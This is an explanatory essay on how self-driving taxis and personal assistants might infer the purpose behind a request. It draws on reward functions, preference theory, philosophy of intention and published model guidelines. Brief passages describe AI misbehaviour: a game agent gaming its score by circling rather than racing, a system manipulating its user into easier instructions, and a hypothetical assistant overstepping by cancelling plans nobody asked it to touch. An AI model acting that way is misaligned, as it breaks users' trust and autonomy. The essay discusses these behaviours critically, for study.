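# Inferring the purpose behind a request: context-dependent goals in personal AI assistants and self-driving vehicles

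## One request, several possible reasons

Inferring a person's purpose means working out why they want what they asked for. The problem arises for any machine that takes instructions, and it is especially clear in self-driving taxis and in personal assistants, the programs that read a user's calendar and mail and act on them. People seldom give their reasons when they ask for something. A taxi passenger who says, "Take me to the hospital, quickly," may be collecting relatives who are ready to come home, going to an appointment, or having a heart attack. A good human driver would handle the trip differently in each case, even though the words and the destination are the same.

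If she is collecting relatives, the driver heads for the main entrance or the pick-up bay. They will need a ride back, so he waits, or parks nearby and gives her his number. He might suggest that she ring the ward to say the car is close. "Quickly" means little more than "without dawdling", and it may not apply at all on the way back with someone frail in the rear seat.

An appointment puts a deadline on the trip. The driver would naturally ask what time she is due, because arriving very early gains her nothing and missing the slot may make the journey pointless. He also needs to know which building she is going to, since on a large site it can be a long walk from the main door. He can leave once she gets out. If traffic is bad, it helps to call the clinic.

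If the passenger is having a heart attack, the driver may do best to pull over and call an ambulance, whose crew can start treatment at the roadside. If the hospital is very near, he may instead drive to the emergency department as fast as he safely can, with a call ahead so that staff meet the car. He watches the passenger as well as the road, and stays until somebody has taken charge of her.

Nobody tells the driver which of these trips he is on, but he can see her face, hear her breathing and ask. A robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself with no human driver aboard, has fewer ways of finding out. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* contrasts a human driver, who can shout or shake a sleeping passenger awake, with a robotaxi's remote assistants, employees who monitor the cars from a distance and have loudspeakers and interior cameras. The rider also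 has few ways to communicate. In a statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said a rider can change the destination, add a stop, have the car pull over, or contact the company's support staff or 911. Riders can give a reason only when they contact support or 911, where a person hears it. Har (2025), in *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi*, described an urgent hospital trip in which the company's support team noticed "unusual activity" in the car, called the rider and alerted 911.

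Personal assistants face the same difficulty with an instruction like "cancel my Friday meetings". A user who is ill probably wants a short apology sent to everybody and no new dates yet, since she doesn't know when she will be well. A user who is travelling may want the meetings moved, and may be happy to keep the one she can take by phone from the train. A bereaved user may want the meetings cancelled without explanation, her manager told, and no cheerful prompts about rebooking. She probably needs help with the following week too. An assistant that only clears Friday's calendar follows the instruction in all three cases, but it leaves the ill user's colleagues guessing, cancels a call the traveller could have taken, and leaves the bereaved user to write to people herself.

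### The terms

A *request* is what the person says or enters, such as a destination in an app or an instruction to an assistant. A *preference* is the person's ranking of options. The passenger prefers the fast road to the scenic one, and she may well do so in all three versions of the story.

A *purpose* is the reason she wants what she requested, and it determines what counts as success. For the appointment, success is being in the right waiting room when the clinic calls her name. For the heart attack, success is treatment, and getting to the hospital is only one way to get it.

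Here, a system's *goal* is a state of the world that somebody has set it to bring about, such as the car being at the hospital's main entrance. A system can reach its goal and still fail to serve the passenger's purpose, as when the car parks at the main entrance but the passenger needs the emergency department, which is at the back. *Context* is the set of facts about the occasion that change what a request is for or how the system should meet it, such as the time of day, the passenger's breathing, or a letter from a clinic in her inbox.

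Researchers do not use "values", "goals" and "preferences" consistently. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on how to make AI systems act in line with human values, and found the three terms used interchangeably throughout. They propose an order in which values are the most general and abstract, goals form when values are applied to a particular situation, and preferences are priorities among options that follow from both values and goals. They add that inspecting a goal does not necessarily reveal the values that led to it. A request can likewise be clear without revealing its purpose, as when a passenger gives "the hospital" as a destination without saying why they are going.

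### How developers tell systems what people want

In a self-driving vehicle, the planner is the part that chooses a path for the next few seconds. It typically compares several candidate paths and gives each a score. *PlanWAM* (2026) sets out the score that NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for such planners, applies:

score = no at-fault collision × stays in drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

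A path that fails either of the first two terms loses its score, however well it does on the rest. Inside the bracket, time to collision rewards staying clear of imminent crashes, progress measures how far the path advances along the route, and comfort penalises harsh acceleration and jerky movement.

The weights fix how much comfort can be traded for progress. If each term runs from 0 to 1, losing 0.2 of progress lowers the score by one twelfth, the same as losing 0.5 of comfort. A passenger with chest pain would presumably give up more comfort for the same progress than one on her way home from surgery, but the formula has no input for either fact.

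*PlanWAM* describes a benchmark's scoring rule, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses the same weights of 5, 5 and 2 in a working planner. The planner generates a short video of what would follow from each candidate path and scores the result. When it predicts a conflict with another road user, the progress term rewards slower motion. In one scene with a pedestrian crossing, carrying on scored 0.0648 and braking scored 0.9789. The planner therefore adjusts what counts as good progress, but only in response to the traffic outside the car.

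Companies publish less detail. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using rewards and penalties in simulation to train driver models to produce "safe, comfortable, and compliant" actions. A separate program, the Critic, looks for bad driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists the Critic's criteria as ranging from safety and traffic law to smooth turns and comfortable braking. Neither account gives the weights of these criteria or includes the passenger's reason for travelling among them.

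A scoring rule of this kind is called a *reward function*. It scores outcomes or actions, and developers train or program a system to maximise the score. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out behaviours, and those that raise the score become more likely in future. One well-known program learned Atari games this way, from the points alone. The system's behaviour therefore depends on what the rule rewards. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that people asked what they want from a self-driving car answer "collision avoidance", but turn out to want much more, since a car that brakes at everything makes them sick. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further in the same article. He thinks nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in advance, so a system that maximises a written-down reward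 function will end up misaligned with what people want.

The language models behind assistants get much of their sense of a good answer from comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r such that the scores predict the choices. In the usual form, the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is

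P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73 per cent. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward function is learned rather than written, which partly answers Russell's complaint, because nobody has to draw up the list. Records of choices or of comparisons between options are called *preference data*, and they seldom include the reason behind a choice.

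*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and works back to the reward function that would explain it. Russell developed the approach in 1998 and later refined it with Andrew Ng. Suppose a commuter regularly pays a three-dollar toll to save ten minutes but refuses a six-dollar toll for the same saving. Any reward function that explains her driving must value those ten minutes at between three and six dollars. Her choices on other roads narrow the range and reveal other preferences, such as a dislike of left turns. Rankings can also help. Scott Niekum's group at the University of Texas at Austin showed robots human demonstrations sorted from worse to better, and had the learning algorithm look for what became more frequent in the better ones. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the method to route recommendation, with hundreds of millions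 of states and recorded trips, and reported a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality. The result shows which routes people favour, which is extremely useful for getting a passenger to the hospital, but it doesn't show what the passenger will need on arrival.

### Tegmark's airport

In *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017), an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0* for general readers, the physicist Max Tegmark divides the task of aligning an AI's goals with human ones into getting it to learn those goals, adopt them, and retain them as it grows more capable. His main worry is a future superintelligence, and the second and third tasks mostly concern that. The first task also applies to a self-driving taxi, since he writes that an AI learning our goals must work out "not what we do, but why we do it".

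Tegmark gives the example of a passenger who asks a future self-driving car to take her to the airport as fast as possible. The car takes her literally, and she arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. When she protests, the car can fairly answer that this is what she asked for. Tegmark also shows why an AI can't quickly infer people's goals by watching them. Suppose it sees a firefighter run into a burning building and carry out a baby. The firefighter may value the baby's life above her own safety, but on that evidence alone she could equally have been cold or wanted the exercise. Tegmark hopes that observing many people in many situations will rule out the silly explanations.

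The airport story illustrates literal-mindedness well, but purpose less well. The car lacks information about preferences that nearly every passenger shares and nobody bothers to state, such as not wanting to be sick. Tegmark's remedy is a detailed model of the world that includes those preferences. Designers can provide much of this through defaults, and the planners described above already have a comfort term and penalties for dangerous driving. Such defaults don't distinguish between the three hospital passengers, because all three want to get there and would rather not be sick.

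*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated robotaxi that uses a language model to turn whatever the passenger says into one of three commands, fast, comfort or stop. Each command has its own reward function. The reward for speed is twice as high in fast mode as in comfort mode, but both modes deduct ten points for exceeding the speed limit. Before acting, the assistant asks the passenger to confirm its interpretation. It classified 32 of 33 test requests correctly. The one error was a request to stop that it misclassified as a request for comfort, which the designers rightly treat as a safety issue.

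If the hospital passenger were in that taxi, the assistant would most likely ask whether she wants it to drive faster. She would say yes whether she was collecting relatives, going to an appointment or having a heart attack, so the system would confirm the request without finding out which trip it was on. Driving faster would not save much time either. Across the simulated runs, the fast mode averaged 4.508 metres per second and the comfort mode 4.396, a difference of about 2.5 per cent, because both modes stop at red lights and queue behind other cars. For the woman having a heart attack, what matters is which door the car stops at and whether anyone has called for help.

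What is a purpose, if a system can understand a person's request and preferences and still miss it? Can a system infer a purpose from what it can see, hear and look up? How sure should it be before acting on its guess, if a mistake could send an ambulance to meet a woman with a routine appointment or leave a woman with a heart attack at the main entrance?

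## How a purpose differs from a preference

Let X be the set of options open to a person, and let x ≽ y mean that she would choose x over y or is happy with either. Her preferences over X are just the full list of these comparisons. Her purpose divides outcomes, including ones nobody has offered her yet, into those that achieve what she set out to do and those that don't.

One way to tell a purpose from a preference is to take away what someone asked for and see what could replace it. Suppose two passengers ask a self-driving car to take them to the same hospital, one because she is having a heart attack and the other to collect relatives. Both prefer the bypass to the road through town, and the road through town to the river road, so their route preferences don't distinguish them. If a burst pipe then closes the emergency department and the main entrance, the first passenger needs another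 emergency department. The second still needs to reach her relatives, so another hospital won't help her, but a side gate will if the staff have moved them there.

The test also works when the destination is still available. If the relatives have already gone home by bus, their driver has no reason to finish the trip, even though the hospital is open and the bypass is clear. The patient's trip can also end early if an ambulance crew meets the car.

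Testing one substitution may not be enough to identify a passenger's purpose. Neither a passenger with an appointment nor one collecting relatives can use a different hospital, since the first passenger's consultant and the second's relatives are at the original one. Suggesting a later trip distinguishes them, because the first might accept an appointment next week, but relatives already waiting outside need a car today.

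The ranking of routes did not include the patient's preference for the second hospital over the side gate, or the opposite preference of the woman collecting relatives, and nobody could have inferred either from it. An economist might rightly call these further preferences. Whether a larger ranking would be enough depends partly on how much an observer can infer from people's choices.

### Sen's guest and the last apple

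Economists have often tried to study choices without considering the reasons for them. In the theory of revealed preference, an observer infers how a person ranks the options from her choices, and requires only that those choices be consistent. A typical condition is that someone who picks an item from a long menu should still pick it after some of the other items are removed.

Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that this idea is confused. On his account, nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote one of his examples. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or have nothing, and out of politeness she has nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken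 one. If C(…) stands for what she chooses from a menu, then

C({nothing, apple 1}) = nothing

C({nothing, apple 1, apple 2}) = apple 1

The first choice ranks taking nothing above taking apple 1, and the second ranks taking apple 1 above taking nothing, so no single ranking of the options produces both. Yet her behaviour makes sense if we know that she won't take the last apple. If she had no such scruple and was simply hungry, the same two choices would be puzzling. The choices are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them which guest is confused. Sen kept to this view in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), where he set out to answer yes.

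A defender of rankings can treat "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options, so that a guest may rank the first below having nothing and the second above it. This works only because the defender already knows about politeness. A ranking could just as easily distinguish an apple taken on Tuesday from one taken on Thursday, but nobody uses that distinction to explain the guest's choice. Redescribing the options therefore relies on the outside information that Sen said it would need.

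A passenger might choose a hospital's main entrance on Tuesday, when she is visiting a friend, and its emergency entrance on Thursday, when she has chest pain. Her choices are consistent because each entrance suits the purpose of that trip. A reward model fitted to those two choices alone would give the entrances equal scores, since she chose each once, and equal scores would be wrong for both trips.

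### How reasons produce preferences

Sen's argument shows that an observer needs something besides choices. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have worked out a formal account of what that could be. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, start from a set of possible reasons. A reason is a proposition, such as "the food is healthy", that is true of some alternatives and false of others. At any moment only some reasons motivate a person, and M is the set of those that do. They propose two axioms:

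1. If the same motivating reasons are true of x and y, she is indifferent between them.
2. If new reasons begin to motivate her, but none of them is true of x or y, her preference between x and y stays as it was.

They prove that a person satisfies both axioms exactly when one "weighing relation", written ≥, ranks combinations of reasons and yields her preferences in every state of mind:

x ≽ y, given M, exactly when {reasons in M true of x} ≥ {reasons in M true of y}

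Their example concerns health care. Suppose a person ranks care that is both available to everyone and cheap for her first, care that is only available to everyone second, care that is only cheap for her third, and care that is neither last. When both reasons motivate her, she prefers universal but expensive care to cheap care that excludes some people. When only the cost motivates her, she prefers the cheap care. Her preference has reversed, though she weighs the reasons as before. Similarly, a woman can be the patient one week and the driver collecting relatives the next without any change in her character.

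The weighing relation can be circular even when the preferences it yields are not. Dietrich and List imagine a market with three cars, each of which has exactly two of the properties fast, big and environmentally friendly. A buyer may weigh fast above big, big above environmentally friendly, and environmentally friendly above fast, and still rank the three cars without circularity in every state of mind. An observer therefore can't always fill in a missing comparison of reasons by chaining the known ones. The circularity disappears if the market also offers cars with one of the properties or none.

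In later work they bring in the context of the choice. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, write P(x, K) for all the properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) for the properties that matter to the person in that context. She sees the option as the overlap of the two, and chooses whatever looks best to her when seen that way:

x as seen in K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

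C(K) = the options in K whose bundles, as seen in K, she ranks highest

Some properties of an option are the same in every context, such as an apple's being small. Others depend on the context, such as being the last of its kind. A character called Polite Pauline prefers any fruit that is not the last of its kind to any that is, and otherwise prefers big fruit. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she sees each apple as "small, polite" and the banana as "big", and takes an apple. Her choices would break the rules of the older theory, but a stable ranking of bundles of properties explains them.

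The hospital trip fits the same scheme. Suppose three properties matter: whether the trip is fast, whether it ends at an open emergency department ("care"), and whether it ends where the relatives are ("relatives").

| Option | Seen by the patient | Seen by the woman collecting relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital by the bypass, everything open | care, fast | relatives, fast |
| Hospital through town, everything open | care | relatives |
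| Side gate by the bypass, emergency department shut | fast | relatives, fast |
| Second hospital, farther away | care | none of the three |

In the first two rows, both women prefer the bypass. After the closure, the patient chooses a slower trip with care over a fast trip without it, so she goes to the second hospital. The other woman goes to the side gate. The scheme predicts both choices without anyone having seen what either woman does when a hospital is closed. Dietrich and List also require that what matters to someone differ only if the context differs. Here the difference would be chest pain on one trip and a call from the ward on the other, and a driver might notice or ask about either.

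A purpose is the property on which the value of the others depends. Speed, for example, is worth a great deal to a patient if the trip ends in care, but very little otherwise. Other properties can influence what a person does without being the purpose. In one example, a character called Weak-willed William forgets his manners when he smells chocolate, and a passenger may likewise take the bypass because she enjoys it.

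A ranking alone predicts a person's choices only when she faces a menu already observed or a new menu of options already ranked. Her reasons can predict more, because the properties she cares about can appear in new combinations. Dietrich and List define a cautious predictor, which covers only menus offering the same bundles of properties as a menu already observed, and bolder ones, which disregard properties that don't matter to her. The bolder predictions are accurate only if her reasons still apply in the new contexts. Dietrich and List note that if none of the observed menus included luxury goods, the observer cannot know how their presence would affect her motives. Similarly, a taxi company whose records include no hospital closures has little basis for predicting what passengers want when a hospital closes.

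### Purposes for robots

Roboticists have reached a similar idea from a practical problem with some robots that learn by exploring on their own. These robots are programmed to seek out what is new or surprising, so they may spend their time learning things that nobody needs. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, propose steering such robots with purposes. They define a purpose as what the designer or user wants from the robot, as that person represents it.

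Their framework has three levels. The top level is the human purpose, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The middle level is the robot's internal version of that purpose, which they call a desire. Designers build in some desires, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robot learns others from its users. The bottom level consists of the places where the robot works, called domains, and in each domain the purpose corresponds to particular states of the world. Sorting fruit may mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in the next.

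The robot is aligned when its desire and the user's purpose pick out the same state in every domain. If g(d) stands for the state picked out in domain d, the condition is

g_robot(d) = g_user(d) for every domain d

This is close to the substitution test. A taxi set to reach a particular hospital will take a patient who needs emergency care to the right place until that hospital's emergency department closes. Baldassarre and colleagues would call the taxi's error a failure to align the desire with the purpose, which goes unnoticed while the department is open. They distinguish it from a failure of grounding, in which the robot has the right desire but doesn't know what would satisfy it locally. A taxi set to find emergency care would fail in that way if its map still listed the closed department as open.

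The definition is limited to what the user wants from the robot and leaves out why she wants it. She may want fruit sorted for a market stall or for making jam. Bruised fruit would be fine for jam and bad for the stall, but the purpose, "fruit sorted into different containers", is the same in both cases. The framework still gives a precise account of how an aim can stay the same when the surroundings change, even if the user could give a further reason for that aim.

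### The case against preferences as the target

If people build their preferences out of reasons, a developer who trains a system to satisfy preferences may be aiming at the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make that case against what they call the preferentist approach. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People do not choose as the usual learning methods assume, by maximising a utility function with some random error.
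2. Even a thoughtful person's preferences may not fit a utility function, because she has options that she cannot rank.
3. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking leaves those out.
4. The theory of rational choice does not say which preferences are acceptable.
5. Preferences change, and they conflict across contexts, so "satisfy her preferences" is not a definite instruction for a system that helps with many parts of her life.
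6. Therefore AI systems should meet standards suited to the roles they fill, and the people with a stake in those roles should agree on the standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first criticise a model of choice in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, a person chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to choosing perfectly. Real mistakes are more systematic. People respond to how a choice is worded, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge small probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and attention. A defender of preferences can accept all of this and build a better model of error, so this criticism alone is only a limited objection to preferences.

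Options that a person cannot rank are a more serious difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal. A utility function has to give each option a number, and an assistant acting on those numbers might nudge her towards a decision she has not made. This matters much more for careers and emigration than for taxi rides. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another within a narrow task.

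The third premise bears on the hospital trip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it records that one option is better but not why. Without the reasons, they argue, a system is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in a way that person would endorse. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, of which preference data record only the last: the person evaluates each option by several distinct standards, works out where possible how those standards trade off in this context, and then decides.

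The fourth premise in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument concerns a gap in the theory of rational choice. The theory covers how to pursue whatever one prefers, but it can't explain why a preference for a faster ride should give way to a pedestrian's safety. Standards for the driver's role can explain this. They also explain why a competent driver gets help for a passenger with chest pain, even if she asked only to be taken to the front door and would have given a smooth ride five stars. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want task-specific standards for systems with a narrow job, and they propose the ideal of a good assistant as the standard for general assistants.

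A standard of this kind guides what a driver does about someone's purpose, but he still has to discover that purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the other person's goals and then asking whether the action advanced them. A sceptic might add that preferences come back in when stakeholders negotiate, because each will argue for what she prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a judgement about a norm from an all-things-considered preference. The distinction is real, since a man may think that taxis should keep to the speed limit and still want his own to hurry. They present their case as a broad critical review with brief arguments. It gives good grounds for doubting that preferences are enough, but most of the work of writing the standards remains to be done.

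### People as setters of their own ends

In *Humanity Compatible*, Ava Thomas Wright (2023) raises a moral objection to the preference model, directed at Stuart Russell's proposal for machines. Russell proposes that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, which gives the machines a reason to seek guidance before acting. Wright considers this an important advance. But a machine that learns objectives from behaviour needs some prior idea of what human objectives are like, and Russell treats them as the satisfaction of preferences over complete future lives.

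Wright replies with an argument from Kant. People are morally responsible for their choices, which implies that they can act for moral reasons and not only on inclination. They can adopt an end such as helping others, or keep an important promise because breaking it would be wrong. A machine that models people only as satisfying their preferences leaves out this capacity. It will then treat their decisions merely as a means to good results, when it ought to treat them as having authority of their own.

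Wright's main case, which draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, is a person who refuses a medical treatment because she fears the pain, even though she knows the treatment would serve her overall good. On the economic model, Wright says, her refusal has to be a mistake that better information would correct. A machine built on that model might decide that she "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into it. A Kantian machine would assume that she has made her own happiness an end and that the treatment would promote it, but not that she has chosen the treatment. It would first respect her decision and then help her with the fear.

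The worry applies to purposes too. Suppose the passenger with chest pain says halfway there, "I can't face it, take me home." A taxi that has correctly inferred she was going for treatment could treat her new request as an obstacle to her real purpose and drive on. Learning purposes helps here only if designers treat a purpose as something the passenger sets and can abandon, so that the system's estimate of it never overrides her decision.

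Russell's side can answer that a machine uncertain about her objectives should treat her refusal as evidence about them, and that if she strongly dislikes being overruled, that dislike counts among her preferences. Wright anticipates this reply and says the machine would then, at best, treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the attitude behind the machine's behaviour, which seems hard for an engineer to test for. The Kantian design also needs a way to tell a panicked refusal from a considered one, and Wright offers no method for this.

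### Whether a purpose is only a preference in context

One could object that talk of purposes adds nothing, because people want different things in different circumstances and a utility function can capture this by taking context as a second input, written u(option, context). The second hospital then scores higher than the side gate when the context is chest pain, and lower when relatives are waiting. Every answer in the substitution test becomes a comparison between two such scores.

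This is right as a claim about representation, and Dietrich and List show why. We can relabel the options in any pattern of choices, however erratic, so that each label includes the context, such as "the side gate on this occasion" and "the side gate on that one". Each relabelled option then occurs in only one context, so no two choices can conflict and some ranking always fits, whether the choices are those of Sen's guest or of someone who decides everything by tossing a coin.

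The problem with the result, as the coin-tosser shows, is that a function that could have fitted any choices gives no guidance about the next one. Dietrich and List compare it to answering "I preferred one to the other" when somebody asks why you became a teacher and not a banker. Filling in the function case by case is also impractical. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a trip make 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible contexts, and if every context is treated separately, an observer who sees a choice in one learns nothing about the others.

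An engineer would usually fit a smooth function, so that choices in one context inform the estimates for similar contexts. The results then depend heavily on which contexts count as similar. A woman fetching her sister and a newborn at three in the morning and a woman with chest pain at the same hour may both ask to go "quickly" to the same hospital by the same route, but they need different things if the emergency department closes. To handle both requests correctly, the function must respond to the reason for the trip. Part of the function then serves as a purpose, whether or not the engineer calls it one.

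A system can't learn this function from choices made while the hospital is open, because both women choose alike until it closes. Many different functions fit those choices equally well and differ only in what they predict after the closure. Researchers have also proved that this problem arises. So u(option, context) can represent a purpose that a system can't learn from choices alone.

The weakness of this reply is that it also counts against purposes. Dietrich and List accept that several sets of reasons may explain the same choices. They prove that whenever an observer can explain a person's choices by motives that vary with the context, the observer can also explain them by fixed motives, with the context among the things she cares about. If choices were the only evidence, a purpose would be as hard to recover as a context-indexed preference.

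Dietrich and List would also use what people say about their reasons as evidence. Purposes have a practical advantage here, because a passenger can state her purpose in a few words but could not report her utilities for a million contexts. If a driver asks what she is going for and she answers that she is fetching her mother, he knows what to do about the closed entrance, about a change of ward, about her mother having left already, and about many other things that neither of them has thought of.

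Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out a different problem, which affects systems that add up their scores across contexts. If R(s, c) is the reward for state s in context c, such a system maximises

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

It then gains by getting into contexts where reward comes easily, for instance by persuading its user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. They would prefer a system that ranks outcomes within any given sequence of contexts but not between sequences, so that it gains nothing by changing the context. They concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale, and that other safeguards might work. The danger is greatest for an assistant that plans across months of someone's life, and much smaller for a taxi that scores each trip separately, because the taxi has much less opportunity to influence its future contexts. So the argument is an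 objection to one way of using u(option, context), not to the notation itself.

Much of the objection holds. If the context includes everything relevant, including the passenger's reason for travelling, then u(option, context) ranks the options as someone who knew her purpose would, and an engineer loses nothing by writing it that way. The notation is convenient when the purpose is uncertain, because a planner can score each option under each possible purpose and weight each score by the probability of that purpose. The objection also helps decide how finely to divide purposes. A taxi need not distinguish two purposes if the difference would never change what anyone should do. For example, it makes no difference to the driver whether the passenger is collecting a brother or a cousin, but it does matter whether she is collecting him or only visiting, because he will need a seat home if she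 is collecting him.

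## Which purpose to serve, and whose

Most requests have several purposes, each serving the next. Suppose a man asks a robotaxi to take him to the hospital where his mother is a patient. He wants to get there so he can be with her, and he wants to be with her because he is trying to be a good son. A system designed to serve "his purpose" has to choose one of these.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a way to order such reasons in *Intention* (1957). On her account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" asks for the person's reason rather than a cause. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank with contaminated water, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. He performs a single action, and each answer describes it more broadly. The man in the taxi could answer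 a similar series of "Why?" questions with "to get to the hospital", "to be with my mother" and "because that's what a good son does".

The question doesn't apply if he can truthfully say he didn't know he was doing the thing. If his taxi blocks an ambulance bay while he gets out, and he hasn't noticed, then blocking the bay is an effect of his trip and not one of his purposes. Anscombe thought the questions stop at an answer that shows what the person sees as good in what he is after, and most people would accept "she's frightened on her own" as such an answer.

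Anscombe's question puts the reasons in order, but it doesn't show which of them he has committed himself to. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats an intention as a commitment, which is more than a strong desire. A man who intends to spend the afternoon with his mother works out how to get there, turns down a meeting that would clash, and doesn't reconsider every few minutes, whereas one who would merely like to see her may do none of this. Bratman also holds that plans are partial, so the son can decide on the visit now and leave the choice of entrance and the journey home for later. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) concludes that a machine working at speed may therefore face choices on which a person's explicit intentions give only incomplete guidance.

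By Bratman's tests, the son has settled on reaching the hospital and on being with his mother this afternoon. He may care more about being a good son than about either of these, but he hasn't settled on that in the same way, because he hasn't decided what it requires of him next week and it doesn't determine whether he should stay for one hour or three.

### Too near and too far

Suppose the hospital moved his mother to a rehabilitation unit across town this morning. A car whose goal is to reach the main entrance will take him there, and he will need another ride to reach her. This is literalism, which serves only the nearest reason in the chain. Gabriel gives the example of a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It earned a high score by going round in circles and never finished the race.

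Paternalism is the opposite error. An assistant with access to the son's calendar might try to serve his wish to be a good son by booking a visit for every Sunday, sending flowers, and canceling the drink he had planned for this evening. Each step is defensible, but he asked for none of them. A distant goal can usually be pursued in many ways, and choosing among them is a large part of running one's own life. Distant goals also compete. The son may also be a father and an employee, and a one-hour visit may be how he has already balanced the three roles, in which case an assistant that promotes one of them undoes that balance.

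This suggests that a system should serve the most distant goal the person has settled on, and use the goals beyond it only to interpret his request. The son has settled on being with his mother, so the car should tell him about the transfer and offer to take him to the other unit. Given his wider concern for her, he would probably also want to know when visiting hours end. An assistant could mention that, but it shouldn't reorganise his Sundays.

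The rule works badly when someone has settled on an end by mistake. A woman who takes her chest pain for indigestion may ask to be driven to a chemist, and the most distant end she has settled on is buying antacids. She plainly also wants to stay alive, but has made no plan for that because she sees no threat. A good driver would tell her that chest pain can be serious and suggest the emergency department, but leave the decision to her.

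### Instructions, interests and values

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, lists six things designers could align a system with. The table gives his list and main objections, using the son's trip as the example.

| Align with | What the car would do for the son | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Drive to the address he gave | Literal obedience can defeat the point of the instruction |
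| Expressed intentions | Drive to the unit where his mother is | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Use the route and entrance he usually chooses | Behaviour shows little about rare cases such as emergencies, and people choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | Go where he would ask to go if he knew what the ward knows | A rational and well-informed person can still want to harm himself or others |
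| Interest or well-being | Suggest that he sleep first, if he has been up all night | What is good for one person may wrong somebody else |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, by his standards or society's | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

Gabriel favours the last, mainly because principles can combine the others. A principle might let the son direct the car as he likes within limits that protect other people. Gabriel doesn't claim to know the correct principles, and he thinks the harder task is to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose them.

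Gabriel's list resembles Anscombe's chain, but every reason in the chain, however distant, is the son's own. Halfway down Gabriel's list, the standard changes from what the son wants to what he would want if he knew more, and then to what is good for him whether he wants it or not. A system can therefore be paternalistic in two ways. It can pursue one of his own distant ends by means he hasn't chosen, or it can pursue his good in a sense he doesn't accept. Asking him about his reasons would help correct the first error but would do less to correct the second, because a system that puts his well-being above his wishes can treat his answer as another mistake.

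### What two companies tell their assistants

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published instructions for how their models should interpret requests. Both companies say their models don't always behave as described.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, lists five things for Claude to attend to. A user's *immediate desires* are the outcomes they want from this interaction, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten. *Final goals* are the deeper objectives behind the request. *Background desiderata* are standards the user might not mention even if asked about their final goals, such as keeping to the same programming language.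 In Tegmark's story, not being sick on the way to the airport would belong here. The other two are the user's *autonomy*, or right to decide matters within their own life, and their long-term *wellbeing*.

In Anthropic's example of a final goal, a user who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. If the user wants a repair done in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may object but should then try to do it the user's way. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what somebody "really" wants. This guidance resembles the rule about settled ends, since a more distant goal justifies offering information more readily than it justifies acting.

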